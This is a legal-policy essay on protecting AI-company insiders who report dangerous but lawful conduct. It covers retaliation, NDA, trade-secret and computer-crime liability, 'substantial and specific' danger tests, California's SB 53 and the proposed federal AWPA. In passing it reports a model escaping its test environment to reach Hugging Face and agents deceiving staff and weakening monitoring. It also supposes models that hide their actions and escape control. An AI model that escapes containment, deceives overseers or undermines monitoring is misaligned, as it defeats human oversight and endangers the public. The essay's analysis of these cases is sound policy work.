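# Protecting AI-lab insiders who report dangerous but lawful conduct: retaliation, liability and trade secrets

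## Dangerous work that breaks no law, and what an insider risks by reporting it

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a government agency or a journalist. Whistleblower laws exist because employers can punish people for such reports, and fear of punishment keeps people quiet. The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, said there were about 60 federal whistleblower laws. They cover separate subjects such as meat safety, airline safety and securities violations. State statutes and judge-made rules cover some of the remaining gaps.

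Most of these laws contain a violation test, which protects a report only if it concerns a breach of law. Some instead contain a danger test, which protects a report about a sufficiently serious danger whether or not anyone broke a law. The difference matters at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, because much of what worries their staff is legal. A lawful hazard is conduct that creates a serious danger to the public but violates no law in force. The people best placed to notice one are insiders, meaning current and former employees, contractors, advisers and outside evaluators with non-public knowledge of a developer's work.

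### Why the law trails the technology

A developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training, but legislators can't write a rule against releasing a model with a particular dangerous ability unless they have thought of that ability beforehand. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) compares this problem to the case of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear at first. While the courts worked out an answer, imitators built services on slightly different technology, and lower courts found those lawful until the Supreme Court stepped in in 2005. Napster operated publicly, whereas a dangerous test result can sit on a company's servers where no official will see it.

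Federal policy lets AI developers decide whether to give the government early access to their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order authorises no compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. A bill introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require a review. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to examine a model for abilities that assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. The bill is in committee. Lau, Frame and colleagues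 (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe other proposals at an even earlier stage, including a call from a group of business leaders for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Officials therefore depend heavily on what companies tell them, on incidents, and on insiders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, find it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen this risk beforehand and told a government body about it.

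### The tester's memo

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, contains a hypothetical case that, with a few more details, illustrates the whole problem.

A safety tester joins an AI company in California and signs a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. The tester later finds that a new model gives substantial help to someone seeking a biological weapon once its safeguards are bypassed. The tester tells the company's managers, but the company releases the model anyway, which no law forbids. The tester then sends a regulator a memo that explains the danger and contains confidential evaluation scores.

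Some lawyers would argue that existing law does forbid the release. On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a general California statute about business practices, not on any rule written for AI, and asks a court to intervene on the grounds that the companies are building systems they cannot reliably control. Bullock and Arnold, discussing a similar hypothetical involving cyberattacks, write that after a disaster an enterprising prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits. Neither possibility helps the tester much, because a complaint is only an allegation, such a prosecution would come after the harm, and the tester has to decide now whether to send the memo.

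### The job and the equity

The company's easiest response is to fire the tester. Most American employment is "at will", so an employer can end it without giving or proving a reason. The tester loses a salary and any unvested shares. To get anything back, the tester must show a court or an agency that the law protects this kind of report and that the report was the reason for the firing.

California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, does not help with the first of these, because it protects only reports of violations. The state's newer frontier AI law, SB 53, might help. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, explains that SB 53 protects employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain catastrophic dangers. A safety tester could well qualify, but a contractor or an engineer on an unrelated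 team would not.

Someone SB 53 doesn't cover would have to rely on a judge-made state rule against dismissals that violate public policy. Kohn told TechTarget that about 45 states have such a rule, that it requires no proof of an actual violation, and that it should cover a developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe. In the same article, Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, saw little protection under federal law unless the employee could fit the concern into an existing category such as securities fraud. LawAI adds that even lawyers often find it hard to predict whether a state court will apply the public-policy rule to particular facts, so relying on it is risky for an employee.

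Proving why someone was fired is also difficult. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

A lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggests how the violation test affects the way people describe their own warnings. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, says that his supervisor fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give company leaders a presentation on AI safety. In his complaint, quoted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would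 commit unlawful acts". A lawyer who has to satisfy a violation test has an obvious reason to present a danger as a future offence. xAI had not responded to Kim's allegations when the article appeared.

The tester's equity can be worth more than the job, and the company can withhold it without suing. As far as the share plan or an exit agreement allows, the company can cancel the shares or block their sale. The tester then has to sue and show a right to the money under the contract or under a statute that overrides it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing equity worth about $1.7 million according to Gantt, or nearly $2 million according to Sayidali and colleagues, when he refused to give up his freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

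### The contract claim

The company can sue the tester for breaching the NDA. Broadly, it has to prove a valid agreement, a disclosure that the agreement forbids, and a resulting loss. It does not have to prove that the scores were a trade secret, since an NDA can cover confidential information of much less value. The tester's good intentions are not a defence by themselves. The company can ask for damages, an order against further disclosure and, if the contract says so, its legal fees.

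Courts sometimes refuse on public policy grounds to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower. Bullock and Arnold think the prospect of a lawsuit could still discourage people from reporting, even where the company would probably lose. That seems right, because the tester would have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the defence works, probably while out of a job.

### The civil trade-secret claim

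Federal law defines a trade secret, in section 1839 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2021), as business, scientific or technical information in any form that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value because other people who could profit from its disclosure or use do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

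The company could easily meet the first condition for evaluation scores with passwords, access controls and the NDA itself, but the second is more open to dispute. Before 2016, the second condition depended on whether "the public" knew the information. Congress then replaced those words with the reference to people who could profit from it. Under the current wording, a score whose release would only embarrass the company is a doubtful trade secret. But a rival might pay to know how a model performs on particular biology tasks, how the testers drew out that performance, or which methods defeat the safeguards. A memo that includes such details is more open to a trade-secret claim than one that gives only the conclusion. Retyping the scores from memory would not avoid this risk, because facts an employee has memorised can also be trade secrets under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*,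 a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states.

The owner of the secret brings the civil claim and has to prove misappropriation. This includes disclosing the secret without consent when the person knew, or had reason to know, that they acquired it under a duty to keep it secret. The tester does this by sending the memo, and the company does not have to prove that the tester wanted to make money or hurt anyone.

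Section 1836 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lets a judge order the tester to stop disclosing the secret and award the company its actual loss plus any unjust gain, or else a reasonable royalty. If the tester acted "willfully and maliciously", the judge can add up to twice that amount and the company's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can also have officers seize property, possibly including the tester's laptop, before the tester knows about the case. The company has three years to sue from when it discovered, or should have discovered, the disclosure.

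Damages might be small. If the regulator keeps the memo confidential, no competitor learns anything and the company may struggle to show a loss. The insider would still spend about as much on defending the case.

### Criminal trade-secret charges

The company can report the tester to the government, but only the government can prosecute. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison. The prosecution has to prove, among other things, that the defendant knowingly took or passed on the secret without authorisation, intended to convert it to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

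The economic-benefit requirement in § 1832 should protect the tester. An archived manual page, the U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, says that prosecutors cannot use the section against a person who does not intend anyone to gain economically. A memo to a regulator about a biological weapon does not enrich anyone. The tester's position would be worse if they also sold the story or took the files to a job at a competitor.

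The insider's legal position might also be worse if the memo went abroad. Section 1831, on economic espionage, carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Doyle (2013), in *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, an overview for Congress, notes that it requires only an intent to benefit a foreign government or one of its instrumentalities. According to the Justice Department's manual, the benefit need not be economic. An insider who sent the same scores to another country's AI safety office would therefore lose the best defence available under section 1832. A prosecutor would still have to persuade a jury that a safety warning is a "benefit" under section 1831.

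### The files and the wording of the memo

The tester may also face separate claims over how they obtained the scores. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, a person can be prosecuted for entering a computer system without authorisation or going beyond the access they have, and a company that suffers enough loss can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly, holding that someone who is entitled to open a file does not violate it by opening the file for an improper purpose. A tester who copied scores from a folder they used every day is therefore in a fairly good position under the Act, unlike one who borrowed a colleague's password. California's computer-crime statute, Penal Code section 502, extends to copying data without permission and lets the owner of the data sue. The tester could have to pay damages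 and hand over devices, and in a bad case could be convicted of a crime.

Defamation is probably the company's weakest option. The company, or a manager named in the memo, would have to prove that a false statement of fact reached another person and damaged the claimant's reputation, and that the tester was at fault to some degree. The scores are accurate and truth is a complete defence, so a statement such as "The model answered 70 of 100 questions" is safe. California law also broadly protects statements made to prompt a government agency to act. The memo's other statements carry more risk. For example, "the chief executive hid the results" is a factual claim about a person, and the tester may not be able to prove it. A losing defendant pays damages for the harm to reputation.

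### Protection from the employer and protection from liability

Anti-retaliation protection forbids an employer to punish a worker for making a report and gives the worker a legal claim against the employer if it does. Liability immunity prevents courts from holding the worker civilly or criminally liable for making the report, so it is a defense if the employer sues or a prosecutor brings charges. People often call both "whistleblower protection", but a law can easily provide one without the other.

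Suppose SB 53 covers the tester, and the memo goes to an official the statute lists as a permitted recipient. The company fires the tester, who sues and proves that the memo was the reason. Typical remedies are money and the old job back. The company also sues the tester in federal court over the scores. Winning the retaliation case does not defeat that suit, because retaliation and disclosure of a trade secret are separate questions with different evidence.

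The tester might then invoke the immunity in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (the DTSA immunity), which covers confidential disclosures to officials or lawyers. But it applies only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and the memo describes a danger that, as far as the tester knew, broke no law. If the court rejects the immunity for that reason, the tester can still lose the trade-secret case after winning the retaliation case, and may have to pay damages to the company that illegally fired them.

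A court might treat a company's lawsuit against an insider as retaliation, especially if the case is weak and the company sued to frighten other employees. Gantt notes that SB 53 also applies to contracts that would prevent a protected disclosure, which should help against a claim that the insider broke an NDA. I would not rely heavily on either point, because a trade-secret claim rests on a statute and can succeed without an NDA. A ban on retaliation also binds employers, so it gives no defence against a federal prosecutor.

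An employee who confidentially reports suspected fraud to an official has DTSA immunity if the company sues over trade secrets in the report, but that immunity doesn't give the employee a claim for being fired.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter that was the first prominent statement of this gap by insiders. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that the usual whistleblower laws did too little for them because those laws deal with lawbreaking and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. TIME counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and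 two from Google DeepMind. Six signatories stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
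3. They would support open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property had appropriate protection.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Hilton and colleagues clearly describe the weakness of the violation test but say much less about liability. The first principle would stop a company from enforcing a ban on criticism, which is different from a ban on disclosing test scores. The third leaves trade secrets protected. The fourth comes closest to solving the tester's problem and would help considerably, since it covers disclosure to the public as well as to a regulator. It is unclear from the text whether a promise not to "retaliate" also rules out a trade-secret suit. The signatories asked for voluntary commitments from companies, which could not stop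 a prosecutor from bringing charges.

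## Legal tests for reporting a danger rather than a violation

California Labor Code section 1102.5 is a typical violation test. Under the wording in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes § 1102.5*, an employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a statute or of a local, state or federal rule. The employee can be reasonably mistaken, but must think the company broke some law, and the safety tester from the earlier example knows of no law that it broke.

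California also protects reports of unsafe working conditions, but CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice from a California state university, limits this category to "employee safety or health". A technician's report of a leaking freezer of pathogens in the company's laboratory would qualify, but the tester's memo would not, because it is about a danger to the public.

In 2025 a group of experts appointed by California's governor recognised this gap in a draft report on frontier AI. The draft supported protecting people who report lawful risks, but seemed to limit protection to reports of conduct that violates a company's own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025) commented on the draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*. They strongly advised against such a limit because it would discourage companies from adopting strong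 policies. Employees would be protected for reporting the release of a dangerous model only if their company had a rule restricting such releases. Bullock and Arnold suggested borrowing the test that already applies to federal employees.

### The wording of the existing danger tests

The test for federal employees is in the Whistleblower Protection Act, part of *Title 5* of the U.S. Code. A section of *Title 41* protects people who work for federal contractors and grantees. New York and Illinois protect workers more generally, under *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate) and *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited* (Illinois General Assembly). The railroad rule appears in *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, published by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency.

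| Statute | Danger the report must concern | Belief required | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act, 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) | "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | "reasonably believes" | Anyone, unless a law or a national-security secrecy order forbids it; separate rules cover inspectors general, the Special Counsel and Congress |
| Federal contractor statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" | "reasonably believes" | Listed recipients, including members of Congress, inspectors general, contract officials and responsible company managers |
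| New York Labor Law 740 | "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" | "reasonably believes" | A supervisor or a public body |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, section 15 | "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety" | "good faith belief" | A government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member, among others |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act, 49 U.S.C. 20109(b)(1)(A) | "a hazardous safety or security condition" | "in good faith" | The clause names no recipient |

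All five rules prohibit retaliation. The first four join a danger test and a violation test with "or", so an employee needs to satisfy only one of them. By contrast, New York's older law required a violation that also created a substantial and specific danger. In *Remba v. Federation Employment & Guidance Service* (1990), an employee claimed to have lost a job for objecting to fraudulent billing of New York City. The New York Court of Appeals rejected the claim, mainly because the alleged fraud did not endanger public health and safety. New York courts also held that a reasonable, good-faith belief in a violation was not enough under that law. The state replaced the law in 2022, so an engineer in an AI company's New York office is now protected against retaliation for reporting a lawful hazard to a public body.

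That engineer must usually try to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. New York drops this requirement if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The tester in the example would easily meet the requirement because the tester had already told the company's managers.

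For a tester in California, the contractor statute could be more useful. It protects employees of AI developers that hold federal contracts. A reported violation must be related to a federal contract or grant, but the text doesn't clearly apply that condition to a reported danger. The parallel rule for Defense Department and NASA contractors, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, lists danger as a separate item with no mention of a contract. A company could still argue that the danger must relate to its government work. The tester would also have to report to someone on the statute's list, which includes members of Congress but not ordinary state regulators. The statute doesn't protect employees of intelligence agencies' contractors when the disclosure concerns an intelligence agency's activities or the employee learned of the matter while working for one.

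A tester's reports of danger may be less protected because finding dangers is the tester's job. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010) warned that employees who made disclosures as part of their normal duties had to go outside normal channels to gain protection. Congress has since relaxed that rule, although federal employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must still show that a manager acted in reprisal. California and New York protect a report whether or not it is part of the employee's job.

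### How courts decide what is "substantial and specific"

The leading case is that of Teresa Chambers, who was chief of the U.S. Park Police, which patrols parks and some roads around Washington. In 2003, after the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force, she told a *Washington Post* reporter that short staffing was putting the public at risk. Her department removed her in 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, upheld the removal because it saw her remarks as one side of a policy dispute on which reasonable people could differ.

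In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit sent a whistleblower's claim back to the Merit Systems Protection Board because the board had used the test for gross mismanagement. Under that test, a report about a lawful policy qualifies only if the policy's error is beyond reasonable debate. Danger is a separate category, so an employee can report a danger even if it results from a debatable policy. The same reasoning would help the tester if the company called the release a matter of business judgement.

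The court gave three factors for judging a danger:

1. **Likelihood:** A report should not receive protection if harm could result only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
2. **Timing:** A harm likely in the immediate or near future counts for much more than one likely only in the distant future.
3. **Severity:** The court considers the nature of the harm and its potential consequences.

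The likelihood and timing of the harm determine whether the danger is specific, and its severity determines whether the danger is substantial. The court also quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. A nuclear engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate is protected, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency does too little for the environment is not.

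After Chambers lost again before the board, the Federal Circuit ruled in *Chambers v. DOI* (2010) that one of her statements to the newspaper was protected and another was not. In the protected statement, she had said that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court protected it because it identified a serious harm, a specific cause and a consequence that had already happened. Her expertise in public safety also helped show that her belief was reasonable.

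Chambers's statement that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year was the one that did not qualify as disclosing a danger. She argued that the figure was part of her warning, since a lack of money had left too few officers to keep people safe. The court disagreed because the figure alone did not reveal a danger. She got her job back in 2011.

Lawyers use the same factors outside the federal civil service. Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Protection Law for Employees of Government Contractors and Grantees* cites them for claims under the contractor statute. State courts don't have to follow the Federal Circuit, but the nearly identical wording of the New York and Illinois laws gives courts there a reason to look at its decisions.

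### The tester's memo under these factors

Severity would be the easiest factor for the tester to prove, since a biological attack could kill a very large number of people. The company would probably dispute likelihood. Its lawyer could call an attack speculative because someone would have to want a weapon, bypass the safeguards, obtain the materials and follow the model's help successfully. The tester could reply that testers had already bypassed the safeguards and received substantial help from the model during the evaluation. On timing, people can misuse the model from the day of its release, even if an attack takes longer.

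Some older cases that the Federal Circuit cited in 2010 should help. In one, the board protected a designer of body armour who complained that real anti-personnel mines far exceeded the threat level he had to design for. In another, an employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without suitable experience in charge of safety. Her detailed account of the risks was enough for the case to go ahead, and neither ruling depended on a past injury.

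The tester would probably pass, provided the memo identifies the model, the ability and how it could lead to harm. A complaint that the company is "moving too fast on biology" would look more like the environmental employee's general criticism.

The details that make a danger look specific can also expose the memo to a trade-secret claim. Extra information can hurt the tester too. If the tester included the model's revenue forecast to explain why the company hurried the release, a court could treat the forecast like Chambers's budget figure.

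### Dangers that are improbable, distant and very large

Suppose a researcher at the same company finds that its training method sometimes produces models that hide their actions from the people supervising them. The researcher estimates a 1% chance that a system planned for five years from now will escape human control and kill a million people. That is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, far more than one would expect from two missing patrol cars. But the statute requires the danger to be both substantial and specific. The size of the harm helps show only that the danger is substantial, while its low probability and distance in time count against the danger being specific.

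A judge has some room to protect the researcher, because the court described these considerations as factors to weigh and set no minimum probability. The reactor example also helps, because an inadequate cooling system may never cause a disaster. But an engineer can point to a particular defect in a particular reactor, so the researcher would do better to report the concealment observed in a named model than to lead with the 1% forecast.

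Federal employees have lost cases when their disclosures looked more like forecasts or disagreements about priorities. In *Mahon v. Gilliam*, a board decision available on Cetient, an employee had given managers his opinions about SABRS3, a system for detecting nuclear explosions from space. An administrative judge treated the matter as a policy dispute and rejected his claim that he had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. An AI insider who says a company should spend more on preventing loss of control could get the same result.

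The timing factor suits AI less well than it suits many ordinary hazards, for which a distant harm leaves more time to act. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot recall every copy, so the last chance to prevent a harm may come years before the harm itself. Likelihood is also hard to establish for a new technology with no accident record.

One proposal is to protect any insider who reasonably believes that a disclosure would lower the chance of a catastrophe. The belief is reasonable if a reasonable person with the same knowledge could conclude the same thing. The danger would not need to be likely or imminent. For example, if a catastrophe would kill a million people, a warning that cut its probability from 1% to 0.9% would save 1,000 lives in expectation.

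Another advantage of this test is that it considers the effect of the disclosure as well as the seriousness of the danger. LawAI points out that an overly broad whistleblower law could protect a public disclosure that helps bad actors reproduce a dangerous ability. Under the proposed test, an insider who published instructions for bypassing the safeguards would struggle to argue that this lowered the risk. The insider could much more easily defend sending the same instructions to an official who could get the flaw fixed.

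But the proposal is too broad. An insider could claim that giving a company's secrets to a more careful competitor would slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Almost any criticism of a company's pace could qualify for the same reason. A court would also have to judge what the recipient was likely to do with the information, which the insider may have no way to know. To narrow it, lawmakers could require specific facts and a meaningful reduction in risk, and protect only confidential reports.

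LawAI suggests a more conventional rule that would protect reports based on a good-faith belief in a "substantial and specific" potential danger to public health, public safety or national security. Lawmakers could protect trade secrets by limiting this protection to reports made to a designated government office or hotline. The word "potential" might help cover future harms, but a court applying the Chambers factors could still reject a report of an improbable one. A statute meant to cover such dangers should therefore say explicitly that severe harm can make up for low probability or a long delay. Among recent AI proposals, SB 53 instead uses a catastrophic-risk threshold, and the AWPA protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to certain dangers.

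### Reasonable belief and good faith

Under a reasonable-belief standard, the insider has to believe in the danger, and the belief has to make sense to somebody else. Under Title 5, the test is whether "a disinterested observer with knowledge of the essential facts" that the employee knew or could readily find out *could* reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. The observer does not have to think it the most likely one. This matters in AI because well-informed people disagree widely about the risks, and a minority view can still be reasonable if the insider has evidence for it.

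Good faith ordinarily means honesty. Suppose the tester misreads a chart and sincerely reports scores from a different model. If a label on the chart would have revealed the mistake, the tester acted in good faith but probably lacked a reasonable belief. If the company had mislabelled the chart, the tester could satisfy both standards.

Courts have had to decide which meaning of "good faith" Congress intended in the railroad statute, which leaves the term undefined (Congressional Research Service, *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection for "Good Faith" Safety Reports*, 2022). In *Ziparo v. CSX Transportation* (2021), a conductor said that pressure from supervisors to enter false records was distracting him and his crew from working safely. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that he had to believe honestly that the condition was hazardous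 but did not have to show that his belief was objectively reasonable.

Illinois replaced its "reasonable cause" standard with "good faith" in an amendment that took effect in January 2025. The National Law Review expected this to make claims easier for employees, though Illinois courts had not yet defined the new phrase. A good-faith standard better protects insiders who have incomplete information, which is common in companies that restrict access to sensitive projects. It also protects sincere reports with very little evidence behind them. Such reports do fairly little harm if they go confidentially to an official who can check them, but much more if the insider publishes them.

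An employee can meet either standard despite ill will toward a manager. Title 5 expressly provides that a disclosure does not lose protection because of the employee's motive, so a tester who dislikes the chief executive can still make a protected report about the model.

### Whether danger tests are too vague for employers

Employers can object that "substantial and specific" gives them too little guidance. AI researchers argue about risk all the time, and a manager can't know which arguments a court will later treat as protected whistleblowing. If the company then dismisses one of them for poor work, it may face a lawsuit over a remark that nobody recognized as a report.

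The objection has some force, but an employer can follow the rule without classifying every remark, as long as it doesn't punish people for raising dangers. It can still reject their advice and release the model. It can also dismiss someone for poor work if it has evidence that the work was the reason. A violation test also leaves uncertainty, because managers and employees may disagree about whether a broad statute on business practices applies to a new technology.

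Courts have also dismissed weak danger claims early. Under New York's old law, a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit by a worker who said an employer continually failed to check applicants' immigration status. The court held that such a failure did not create a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. For federal employees, Title 5 also excludes disagreements with lawful policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes the disclosure shows a danger or another listed kind of wrongdoing.

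The contractor statute's history is more direct evidence that lawmakers consider the test workable. Congress introduced the statute as a four-year pilot programme in 2013, made it permanent in 2016 and later extended it to more workers. New York and Illinois also chose the "substantial and specific" wording after decades of federal experience with it. These decisions would be surprising if the test had made ordinary management impossible, though they don't prove that employers find it clear.

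The vagueness may hurt whistleblowers more than it hurts employers. When the *Chambers* case returned to the board after the 2008 ruling, one of its two members considered several of her statements protected and the other considered none protected. In a 2005 report on earlier cases, a U.S. Senate committee complained that the Federal Circuit had defined protected disclosures too narrowly and discouraged employees from coming forward.

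That report predates both *Chambers* rulings, the first of which corrected one narrow reading by the board. An insider still has to predict how a court will apply the factors before reporting a danger, whereas the employer can take legal advice before responding. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty for both by putting examples in the statute, much as the 1978 Senate report gave the example of the reactor. One example could be a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon.

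## California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Two American measures deal specifically with insiders at AI companies, and both include a test for when reports of danger qualify for protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) is a federal bill that three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025. It would protect more people and more kinds of report than SB 53 does. Neither measure gives insiders immunity from lawsuits.

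### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in a short chapter of California's Labor Code. They apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, so they cover only the makers of the largest models.

The chapter protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The tester from the earlier example should qualify. An engineer who makes training run faster probably doesn't, even after reading the same evaluation scores, because the definition depends on a person's duties and not on what they know. Some jobs are hard to classify. A security engineer who guards the model's weights could argue that theft of the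 weights might lead to a critical safety incident, while the company could reply that the job is ordinary computer security.

Earlier versions of the bill defined "employee" more broadly, to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The legislature replaced that term with "covered employee" before passing the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. If an employee and a contractor run the same test for a company, SB 53 protects only the employee.

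Employees outside the definition keep their rights under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute. SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations of SB 53. The training engineer could therefore report that the company had broken one of SB 53's transparency rules, but section 1102.5 would not protect a report of a lawful hazard.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

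A covered employee's report must concern a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. Under the definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, a catastrophic risk has four elements:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model, would materially contribute to the harm.
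3. A single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.
4. In that incident, the model would do something on a short list. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

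The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. A company could use this exclusion against the tester by arguing that the model only repeats what is in textbooks.

The single-incident rule excludes some large harms. Suppose a chatbot reinforces vulnerable users' delusions and contributes to 400 deaths over a year. An employee who warned of this pattern would have no protection under SB 53's danger test, because no single incident kills more than 50 people and the chatbot's behaviour is probably not on the list.

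An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that such a danger exists, but the four elements can be hard to connect. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring while doing internal coding tasks. A covered employee who noticed this before the disclosure could plausibly have called it evading the developer's control. The employee would also have needed reason to think it could lead to a single incident of the required size, and a coding task alone might not have provided that.

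### Reporting under SB 53, and the remedies

Section 1107.1, available in full on FindLaw, allows covered employees to report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list omits journalists and most state agencies. The tester could easily make the mistake of sending the memo to California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports from developers under another part of SB 53 but is not on the list.

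A developer may not retaliate for a protected report, or make or enforce a policy or contract, including an NDA, that prevents such a report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing at least once a year.

Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and share reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but unreasonable fear can therefore use the channel but would be unprotected if the company identified them, which may not be difficult in a team of four testers.

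If the company fires the tester, the tester must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired the tester anyway for legitimate reasons. A company that blamed missed deadlines would probably lose if two colleagues had missed as many and kept their jobs.

The tester can also ask a court for a temporary order before trial, such as one stopping the dismissal. The tester has to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend the order. The company can still discipline the tester for unrelated conduct while the order is in force. A tester who wins can recover legal fees. Section 1107.1 contains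 no formula for lost pay, but it preserves the remedies in other state laws.

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code grants no immunity from civil or criminal liability and does not mention trade secrets, even though it is in a part of the code called "Privileges and Immunities". A whistleblower's argument that a trade-secret suit is itself retaliation would be weakest against a federal trade-secret claim, because a state legislature cannot cancel a right to sue that Congress created.

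### What the AWPA would protect

Under the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), an insider could report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is either any violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Such a failure need not involve a breach of law, a listed weapon or a minimum number of deaths, so a warning about the chatbot and its 400 victims could qualify.

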